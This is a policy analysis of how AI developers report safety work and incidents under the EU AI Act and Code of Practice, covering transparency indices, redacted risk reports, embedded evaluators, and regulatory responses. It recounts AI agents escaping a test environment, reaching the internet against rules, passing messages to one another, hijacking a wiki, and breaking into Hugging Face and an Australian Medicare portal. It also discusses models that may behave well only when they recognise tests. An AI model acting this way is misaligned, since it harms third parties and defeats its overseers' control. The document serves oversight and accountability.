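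The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, covered ten companies, and the highest scores ranged from 47 to 54 (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). In 2024, the eight companies assessed for a second time gained an average of 19 points. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (Stanford University, 2025).

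Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators for the first time since 2023, adding new ones and making several existing ones stricter so that only useful information would earn a point. A company that published exactly the same material in both years could have lost points, so the fall in scores does not prove that companies became more secretive.

The group of companies also changed, with DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney added in 2025. If all four had scored zero, the other nine would have averaged about 58, the same as the 2024 average. The newcomers could explain the whole fall only in that extreme case, so tougher indicators or reduced disclosure probably account for some of it. Separating those last two effects would require scoring the 2024 documents against the 2025 indicators.

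The index is more informative about differences between topics. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the 13 companies share little or no information about the environmental and societal impact of their models. The Act alone won't fill this gap, because it requires developers to give energy figures only to authorities. Stanford HAI also concludes that a company's openness depends mainly on how much it chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than on industry-wide incentives. The 2025 index was published before the leading developers had released their EU summaries, so it can't show whether the Act has changed this.

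### MÖVE's matrix for German public bodies

A German project has scored developers on whether they publish information that the Act lets them keep confidential. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compares 39 language models for use in German public administration. The team works at Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that produces Germany's identity documents. The tests cover both performance, such as how well a model summarises German documents, and governance, including a "transparency matrix" based on the Code of Practice's Model Documentation Form.

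The matrix covers 20 topics from the form, including the model's size, the training process, measures against bias, and the energy used for training. The researchers looked for this information on the provider's website, in official model cards and in the developers' technical papers. They gave 2 points for clear, verifiable information, 1 for partial information and 0 for none. They also checked whether the provider had signed the Code of Practice.

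Two team members scored the answers independently, and the team then had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score them too. The AI's scores differed from the human ones in 27.4 percent of cases, and a team member reviewed those cases and made corrections where necessary. This check is more demanding than the one the Dublin lab used. The differences suggest that even a three-value scale leaves much room for judgement, although some may have been the AI's mistakes.

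A provider can comply with the law and still score low in the matrix. It could give the AI Office a complete file on energy use and get no points for energy because it published nothing. The score is still relevant to a city choosing a model, since the city can't read the AI Office's file.

The total score is less useful than the individual answers. Signing the Code earns the same 2 points as a clear account of the training process, although signing doesn't commit a company to publishing one. The researchers graded two topics leniently, proof of authenticity and methods of access, and expected nearly every model to score close to the maximum on them. A city that wants to limit its energy use would learn more from the answers on training time and energy than from the total score.

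## Reporting safety work to the AI Office and publishing a shorter version

Developers of models with systemic risk write most of their safety reports for the AI Office. Under the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, they write a Safety and Security Framework, which is their general policy for assessing and reducing systemic risk, and a Model Report on each model. The Office receives both in full. Developers may also have to publish a shorter version of each, but the Code largely lets them decide whether to publish and what to leave out.

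The chapter binds only its signatories. Other companies, such as Meta, only have to comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, which does not require them to publish anything about safety.

### What a Framework contains

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, sets out what a Framework contains. Its core is a set of risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous ability that the developer defines in advance. For example, a tier for cyberattacks might begin where a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. At least one tier must be beyond what the current model can do. The developer describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

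Developers must assess four risks for every model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions
- loss of human control over the model

They must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to critical infrastructure or democratic processes.

The Framework names the people responsible for managing these risks. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In the arrangement the Code presumes to be adequate, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development.

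A developer reviews its Framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework no longer works. The review must record each time the developer failed to follow the Framework, and why. But the chapter only requires the developer to send the AI Office the Framework and its updates, not the review. If a breach doesn't lead to a change in the Framework, the Office may have to ask to learn of it.

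### What a Model Report contains

In the Model Report, the developer justifies its decision to release a model. It explains why it considers the risks acceptable, how large a safety margin it allowed, and what would make the justification fail. It also describes how it decided and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

As evidence, the developer gives all the test results that matter for understanding the systemic risks, explains how it ran and scored each test, and compares the model's risks with and without safeguards. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples let the Office see what the model did, so it can question a score that the developer has interpreted too generously.

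The developer also describes every safeguard and its limitations, how it protects the model from theft, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It must tell the Office about discoveries that could change the risks from AI more widely, such as a new architecture that makes training much more efficient. Some of this information would be very valuable to rivals, but the developer may redact the report only where national security laws require it to.

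Few people outside the leading companies can evaluate such a report. In a statement published with the final chapter, its drafters recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

### When the documents are due

Suppose Alder's developer trains a much larger model, Alder 2, that exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. The developer notifies the Commission on Monday 3 May 2027 and plans to release the model on 7 June.

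| Document | Rule | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Framework approved | Four weeks after the notification and two weeks before release, whichever is earlier | 24 May |
| Framework sent to the AI Office | Five business days after approval | 31 May |
| Model Report sent to the AI Office | By the release | 7 June |
| Model Report, if the developer may delay it | 15 business days later | 28 June |

The developer can use the later date only if it provides an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must cover the reasons for release and any changes in the wider risks, but it doesn't have to include the full test results. The Office could therefore receive those results three weeks after the public starts using the model.

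If the developer later adds tools that materially change what Alder 2 can do, it must reassess the risks and update the report before releasing them. Other events, such as a serious incident or the invention of a better test, require an update within a "reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, the developer also updates the report at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model has not changed or if a more capable one is less than a month from release. Every update includes a log of the changes and the reasons for them.

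### What Measure 10.2 says about the public version

Under Measure 10.2, signatories will publish "a summarised version of their Framework and Model Report(s)", along with updates, "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks".

The measure allows a developer to leave details out of the public version of a Model Report "to not undermine the effectiveness of safety and/or security mitigations" or to protect "sensitive commercial information". The public version must still include "high-level descriptions of the systemic risk assessment results" and of the safeguards.

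Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary. In practice the developer decides first, and the AI Office can disagree. A developer could argue that publication is rarely necessary, because the Office already has the full report and can act on it.

That reading is too narrow. The same chapter gives outsiders a part in risk assessment, suggesting that developers collect feedback from users, pay people who find flaws, and support research by academics and civil society. All of this works better if those people know what the developer has already tested. Measure 10.2 also exempts models that are at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The exemption would have little purpose if developers of riskier models seldom had to publish anything.

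The better reading is therefore that a developer should normally publish a summary for a model that brings new risks. But the words "insofar as" limit how much it must publish as well as when, so it can keep the summary short.

The measure also sets no deadline, so a summary could appear months after the model, and it does not require the developer to mark what it removed. A public description of a safeguard can omit its limitations, which belong in the full report. Publication is also a minor part of the Code. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 16 safety commitments, and the final text has ten, the last of which covers both publication and record-keeping.

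### Dividing one safety test between two reports

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. It can serve as the public version of a Model Report, since Measure 10.2 does not prescribe a format.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a test of biological risk that OpenAI also reported in its GPT-5 system card. OpenAI gave a panel of experts a version of the model that answers any request, including harmful ones. The experts tried their own scenarios, then scored how useful the model's guidance was to an expert and to someone less experienced. OpenAI wanted to know how far the model could help a motivated novice do such work competently.

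A developer that ran a similar test could divide the material as follows.

| Detail | Full report | Public version | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, the kind of expert and the version of the model | Yes | Yes | Readers can judge whether the test suits the danger |
| Number of experts and scoring scale | Yes | Yes | A score means little without them |
| Scenarios and the model's answers | Yes, including random samples | No | They could help an attacker |
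| Scores | All of them, with and without safeguards | The overall result and how uncertain it is | Detailed scores could show where the model is most useful to an attacker |
| Safeguards | Full description | Types of safeguard and the purpose of each | Exact settings would help people evade them |
| Known weaknesses | How testers got past the safeguards, how often, and the fix | That they succeeded, how serious it was and whether the fix works | Users need a warning, but not the method |
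| What would make the release unacceptable | Yes | Yes | Outsiders may be the first to notice |

Measure 10.2 clearly requires only the overall result and the general description of the safeguards from the public column. A developer should also publish known weaknesses, waiting until it has fixed them if necessary, because listing the safeguards alone makes a model look safer than the company believes it is.

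The last row is the easiest to publish and among the most useful. If a developer publicly says it considers a model safe because novices cannot use it to complete a particular kind of task, a biologist who sees novices doing so would know that the justification had failed. The statement does not help attackers or rivals.

### What the 2026 reports left out

In 2026, Anthropic published several risk reports with passages removed and let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the originals. METR's reviews are a useful outside check on completeness because METR could tell readers whether the missing passages mattered.

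METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, meaning harmful acts against its developer's intentions, and had access to the unredacted text and other internal material. METR agreed with the main conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from such acts was very low but not negligible. It found the evidence generally clear but the reasoning weak in several places. The model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

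METR also assessed the redactions on four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether its public reasons for doing so were good. For another risk report, on AI that automates AI research, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public text. METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions.

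A later report shows how a summary can mislead without saying anything false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

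METR was right about this. The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was. Anthropic may consider its pace of research a commercial secret, but it had already disclosed most of it by publishing an upper limit. An honest range would have revealed little more to rivals, and nothing about how the company achieved the speed-up.

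OpenAI's system cards include summaries of tests by outsiders. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, the company asked outside reviewers to examine how it had estimated the worst harm someone could cause by retraining the model. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This showed readers where OpenAI and the reviewers disagreed, which a summary of the final results would have left out.

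Google and Meta also allowed some outside scrutiny. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Meta took part even though it had refused to sign the Code.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

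Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, signatories give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of a model on the market, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may be exempt for models that are no riskier than a reference model. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules.

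Access of this kind begins only after release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company uses an unreleased model internally. Its example is an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. According to Apollo, the problem arose long before outsiders usually test a model. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors and controls its models, which nobody can learn by questioning the finished model.

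Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team of embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic wrote that it could not publish some material relevant to its safety work because it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, who use the company's equipment and internal tools.

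OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and reported agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is examining whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce is reviewing the company's tests for deception and manipulation, and Goodfire is analysing what happens inside the models.

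OpenAI's assessors have less access than METR has at Anthropic. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance.

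OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says that standards are lacking. This explains why the companies' terms differ, but not why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the voluntary programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

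### What the companies can remove or delay

Anthropic and OpenAI can both keep confidential material out of an evaluator's report. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. The table compares Anthropic's terms with those in the sample contracts OpenAI published in 2025 for outside testers.

| Evaluator | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can tell readers |
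|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether the findings depended significantly on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | How removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
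| Outside testers at OpenAI, 2025 | Anything, because OpenAI had to approve each publication in writing | Only what OpenAI approved |

OpenAI has given up some control over what its assessors publish since 2025, when it could block a whole publication. They can now publish conclusions it dislikes and explain what they had to leave out. But the ban on results about internal-only models is a serious restriction for a programme meant to find risks before release. Transluce may see such a model behave deceptively and be unable to tell the public until OpenAI releases the model.

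Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not what the employee had said.

The terms let OpenAI "request" redactions, which sounds weaker than Anthropic's right to make them. But if Transluce disagrees, it can appeal only to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive Transluce's findings in full. Neither company's published terms provide for an outside arbitrator.

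OpenAI can also request that an assessor delay publication. METR's description of Anthropic's redaction rights mentions no power to delay. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, a developer normally cannot block or delay an evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after learning of the findings. The developer may delay longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk. The limit covers evaluators who test models on the market, so an embedded evaluator studying an unreleased model probably cannot rely on it. The companies could adopt the same limit in their contracts.

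Evaluators also need financial independence. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. The consultancy Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is less clearly independent, because it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. Such work may make models safer, but it is weaker evidence for the public.

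### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

The first major test of these arrangements came on 5 November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. This matters for loss of control because people have less time to notice and correct a problem if AI systems increasingly build their own successors.

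METR could freely publish its main conclusions about the risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It struggled to describe some of the removals without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

The removals matter more than they would in a report on a simple measurement. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they cannot see it. Anthropic had described its redaction right as narrow, which is hard to reconcile with removing most of the key evidence. Still, the public would have known less without METR, and would not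 have known that Anthropic was withholding so much.

Anthropic's reason for the removals is somewhat persuasive. If faster progress is dangerous, publishing methods that help rivals move faster would increase the danger. But withholding them also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a particular removal serves. An evaluator could help by classifying each removal as protecting either safeguards or commercial information, the two grounds in Measure 10.2.

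A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), and refused to provide either the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

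The AI Office has stronger rights to information than the public. Anthropic signed the Code's safety chapter, so it cannot remove information from a Model Report just because it is commercially sensitive. The report must describe how the company uses the model to develop other models, which covers part of what METR studied. But the Office won't necessarily receive METR's unredacted assessment, because the Code requires developers to pass on evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. The Office might therefore have Anthropic's account of the evidence without METR's criticism of it.

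## Reporting incidents to the regulator and telling the public

The safety reports that developers send to the AI Office mostly describe what could go wrong with a model. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires a separate incident report when a model with systemic risk has caused serious harm. The first major test of this duty came in July 2026, when OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the model that did most of the damage.

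### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
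- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and the definition fits cyberattacks poorly. Suppose an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own, copies a company's private code without causing any deaths or disrupting the power grid. The copying would meet the definition only if it seriously harmed property, or if it exposed personal data and so breached rules that protect a fundamental right.

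The Code of Practice explicitly covers cyberattacks. Its safety chapter sets a deadline for the first report, counted from the day the developer learns its model was involved in an attack.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
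| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Companies that have not signed the chapter have to report "without undue delay", but the Act does not set a deadline in days.

The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission published a template for it in November 2025 and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code contains a similar statement. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) explains that this assurance matters because a company with an ambiguous case is tempted to argue that the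 case falls below the threshold, since reporting it looks like a confession.

The Code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Signatories don't have to report a near miss as an incident, but they must reassess their Safety and Security Framework if near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable.

### Who has to tell the public

Neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice requires anyone to tell the public about a serious incident. Article 55 of the Act requires developers to report incidents only to authorities, not to victims. The Code commits developers to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, but not of their incident reports. No provision requires the AI Office to announce an incident, and the Act's confidentiality rules limit what it can disclose.

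Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. These reports also go to authorities, although the European Commission lists public trust among the duty's aims.

The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, which covers sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, allows a national authority to inform the public about a significant incident, or order the affected company to do so, if this is in the public interest. Data protection law requires a company to tell people when a breach of their personal data puts them at high risk. Either law could apply to a break-in by an AI agent, but the duties would usually fall on the organisation that was attacked, not on the agent's developer.

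### Who learned what about the Hugging Face break-in

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet against OpenAI's rules and left messages for one another | One internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert led on-call staff to a cybersecurity test, which they allowed to continue | On-call staff |
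| 5–7 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service, fixed it and resumed testing | Security staff, but the leaders of the response did not know how significant the agents' messages were |
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
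| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | Neither company knew of the connection |
| 19 July | An alert revealed unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence and found that it matched | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Everyone |

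On 17 July, OpenAI asked about an attack as a possible victim, although its own models had carried it out. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The five-day period for reporting cybersecurity breaches probably started on 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence that its models were involved, and would have ended on 25 July. The earlier escapes had not yet caused the kinds of harm that require a report, but they look like near misses. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

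The public learned of those signals only on 26 August. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that people in the industry were already pressing for more detail in late July. Hugging Face then published an in-depth account, while OpenAI offered seven bullet points (Fortune, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). OpenAI's later technical report ran to 37 pages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the finding that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

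OpenAI also asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published 91 pages on the same day. But the company asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported. That period includes the break-in but not the warnings in May and June or OpenAI's response after 16 July, so the public depends on the company's own account of those.

### Whether the EU learned from a blog post

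Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. However, Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the AI Office.

Commission officials resolved the apparent conflict on 31 July, when they told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to Reuters (Foo, 2026). Benifei was therefore wrong about the Commission, but he may well have been right about Parliament, which Article 55 does not require developers to inform.

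OpenAI connected its models to the attack on 20 July and published the next day, so the Commission's AI Office can have known about OpenAI's role for only a day or so before the public did. The Office knew only because the company told it. Benifei's broader demand, that the Office use its powers more actively, doesn't depend on whether the Office heard before the public.

On 30 July, Anthropic publicly disclosed that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

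### Reports that may not exist

Two smaller OpenAI cases show how little outsiders can learn about the reporting system. In the first, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and exchanged messages on it for two months, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers exposed the episode, and OpenAI, whose leadership had known about it for weeks, confirmed it on 5 September.

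According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received a report on the case but would not give its date. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". Hennis doubts that OpenAI had to report at all, since nobody was hurt, no infrastructure failed, and a wiki filled with agents' messages hardly counts as serious harm to property.

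But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the wiki case. Both accounts seem to rest on the same remarks by Regnier, in which he warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". Since the reports are confidential, readers can't check which outlet understood him correctly. The AI Office could prevent such confusion, without giving attackers anything useful, by publishing a list of the incident reports it has received, with each developer's name and the date.

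In the second case, independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. OpenAI said that the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. This is plausible, but if OpenAI's description is accurate, even a broad interpretation might not cover the case.

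### Whether the Act covers unreleased models

Two models were involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, pointed out that it was already on sale in Europe.

The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident may fall outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep, that Article 2(8) probably excludes the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* similarly argues that Article 55 applies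 once a model is on the market, and the main model never was.

The exemption also has a policy reason. Developers test dangerous abilities so that they can prepare safeguards before release, and some might test less if every test triggered the full set of duties.

The argument that the Act covers the escape is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the escape involved Hugging Face's real servers. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and that definition fits an accidental escape poorly.

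A stronger argument relies on Recital 97, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The recital exempts some purely internal uses, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The next sentence, however, repeats the exclusion for models still in research, development or prototyping. Both sides can therefore cite the recital, which in any case can't override the Act's articles.

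In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research written seven months before the break-in, Pistillo (2025) examined whether the Act covers internal models. According to Apollo Research's summary, they are "not obviously" covered, unlike under a Californian law that mentions them expressly, but four interpretations of the Act could include them.

Under one of these interpretations, the duties for models apply when a company builds its model into an internal system, such as one that writes code for its engineers, and uses that system in the EU. By using the system itself, the company has "put it into service", and under Recital 97 a model inside a system that its developer has put into service counts as placed on the market. Apollo Research argues that the most powerful internal models are normally part of such systems, because they need tools and permissions to be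 useful.

This argument is persuasive for a model that employees use every day, but less so for one that a company is only testing. It also depends on the model being used in the EU, which a company could avoid by keeping the model on the computers of its staff in America. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that anything kept in-house is exempt. The warning is sensible, but it does not show that OpenAI's research model was covered.

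The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol makes it much easier to decide whether the incident was reportable. OpenAI confirms that agents running on Sol copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. An exemption for activity before a model's release can't easily apply to a model already on sale, even if the company was testing a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI therefore had good reason to treat the incident as reportable, whatever the status of the research model also involved. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) also conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the research model had acted alone, the AI Office might have had no right to a report.

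### The Commission's inquiry

The Commission's first formal requests for information, in late August, covered security as well as copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen did not name the companies.

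Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the inquiry into the break-ins public on 14 October. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected any EU-based organisation.

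In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

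A case arguing that OpenAI should have assessed the risks of its research model would be much more ambitious than one about a late or missing report. A finding against OpenAI would extend the Act to work that companies consider exempt, and they would probably challenge it in court. The companies may also argue about dates, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened a few weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines, although the duties already applied. An investigation limited to GPT-5.6 Sol would avoid the question of unreleased models but leave out most of what happened.

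### Nineteen published cases and a late warning to Australia

On 16 September, OpenAI published further cases of its models behaving unexpectedly and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. By 16 October, it had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). No EU rule required it to publish any of them. Researchers can look for patterns across these cases that a single report would not reveal, but many were three to five months old when published.

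In another incident from June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government heard about it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI may not have known for part of those three months, so the whole delay wasn't necessarily a failure to pass on a warning. But the government needed the information more urgently than the public did, because it could secure the portal and check whether anyone had seen patients' records. A later entry in a public collection can't replace a warning to the government. By contrast, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the connection.

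The AI Act would not have helped Australia, because its reports go only to authorities in the EU and an intrusion with minor effects might not count as a serious incident. A developer that wants to do more than the law requires should therefore tell the victim first, in any country and even if the damage seems small.

### Evidence from aviation and cybersecurity

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Proposals for other reporting systems have different and sometimes conflicting aims. The best evidence on whether incident reports should be public comes from older fields.

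People who argue for confidential incident reporting usually cite aviation. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to report unsafe events to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the details that identify the reporter and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. NASA has received around two million reports, many about events that nobody else would have recorded.

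The number shows that people will admit mistakes when they have some protection, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the system has prevented. The lesson applies only partly to AI, because aviation reports come mostly from individuals, whereas Article 55 applies to companies. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but the Code's safety chapter is meant for only a few developers, so removing OpenAI's name from a report about the Hugging Face break-in would have done very little to hide which company was involved.

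NASA's aviation reporting scheme gives no protection for accidents. A separate federal agency investigates those and publishes its findings. An equivalent system for AI would keep near misses confidential and make break-ins public.

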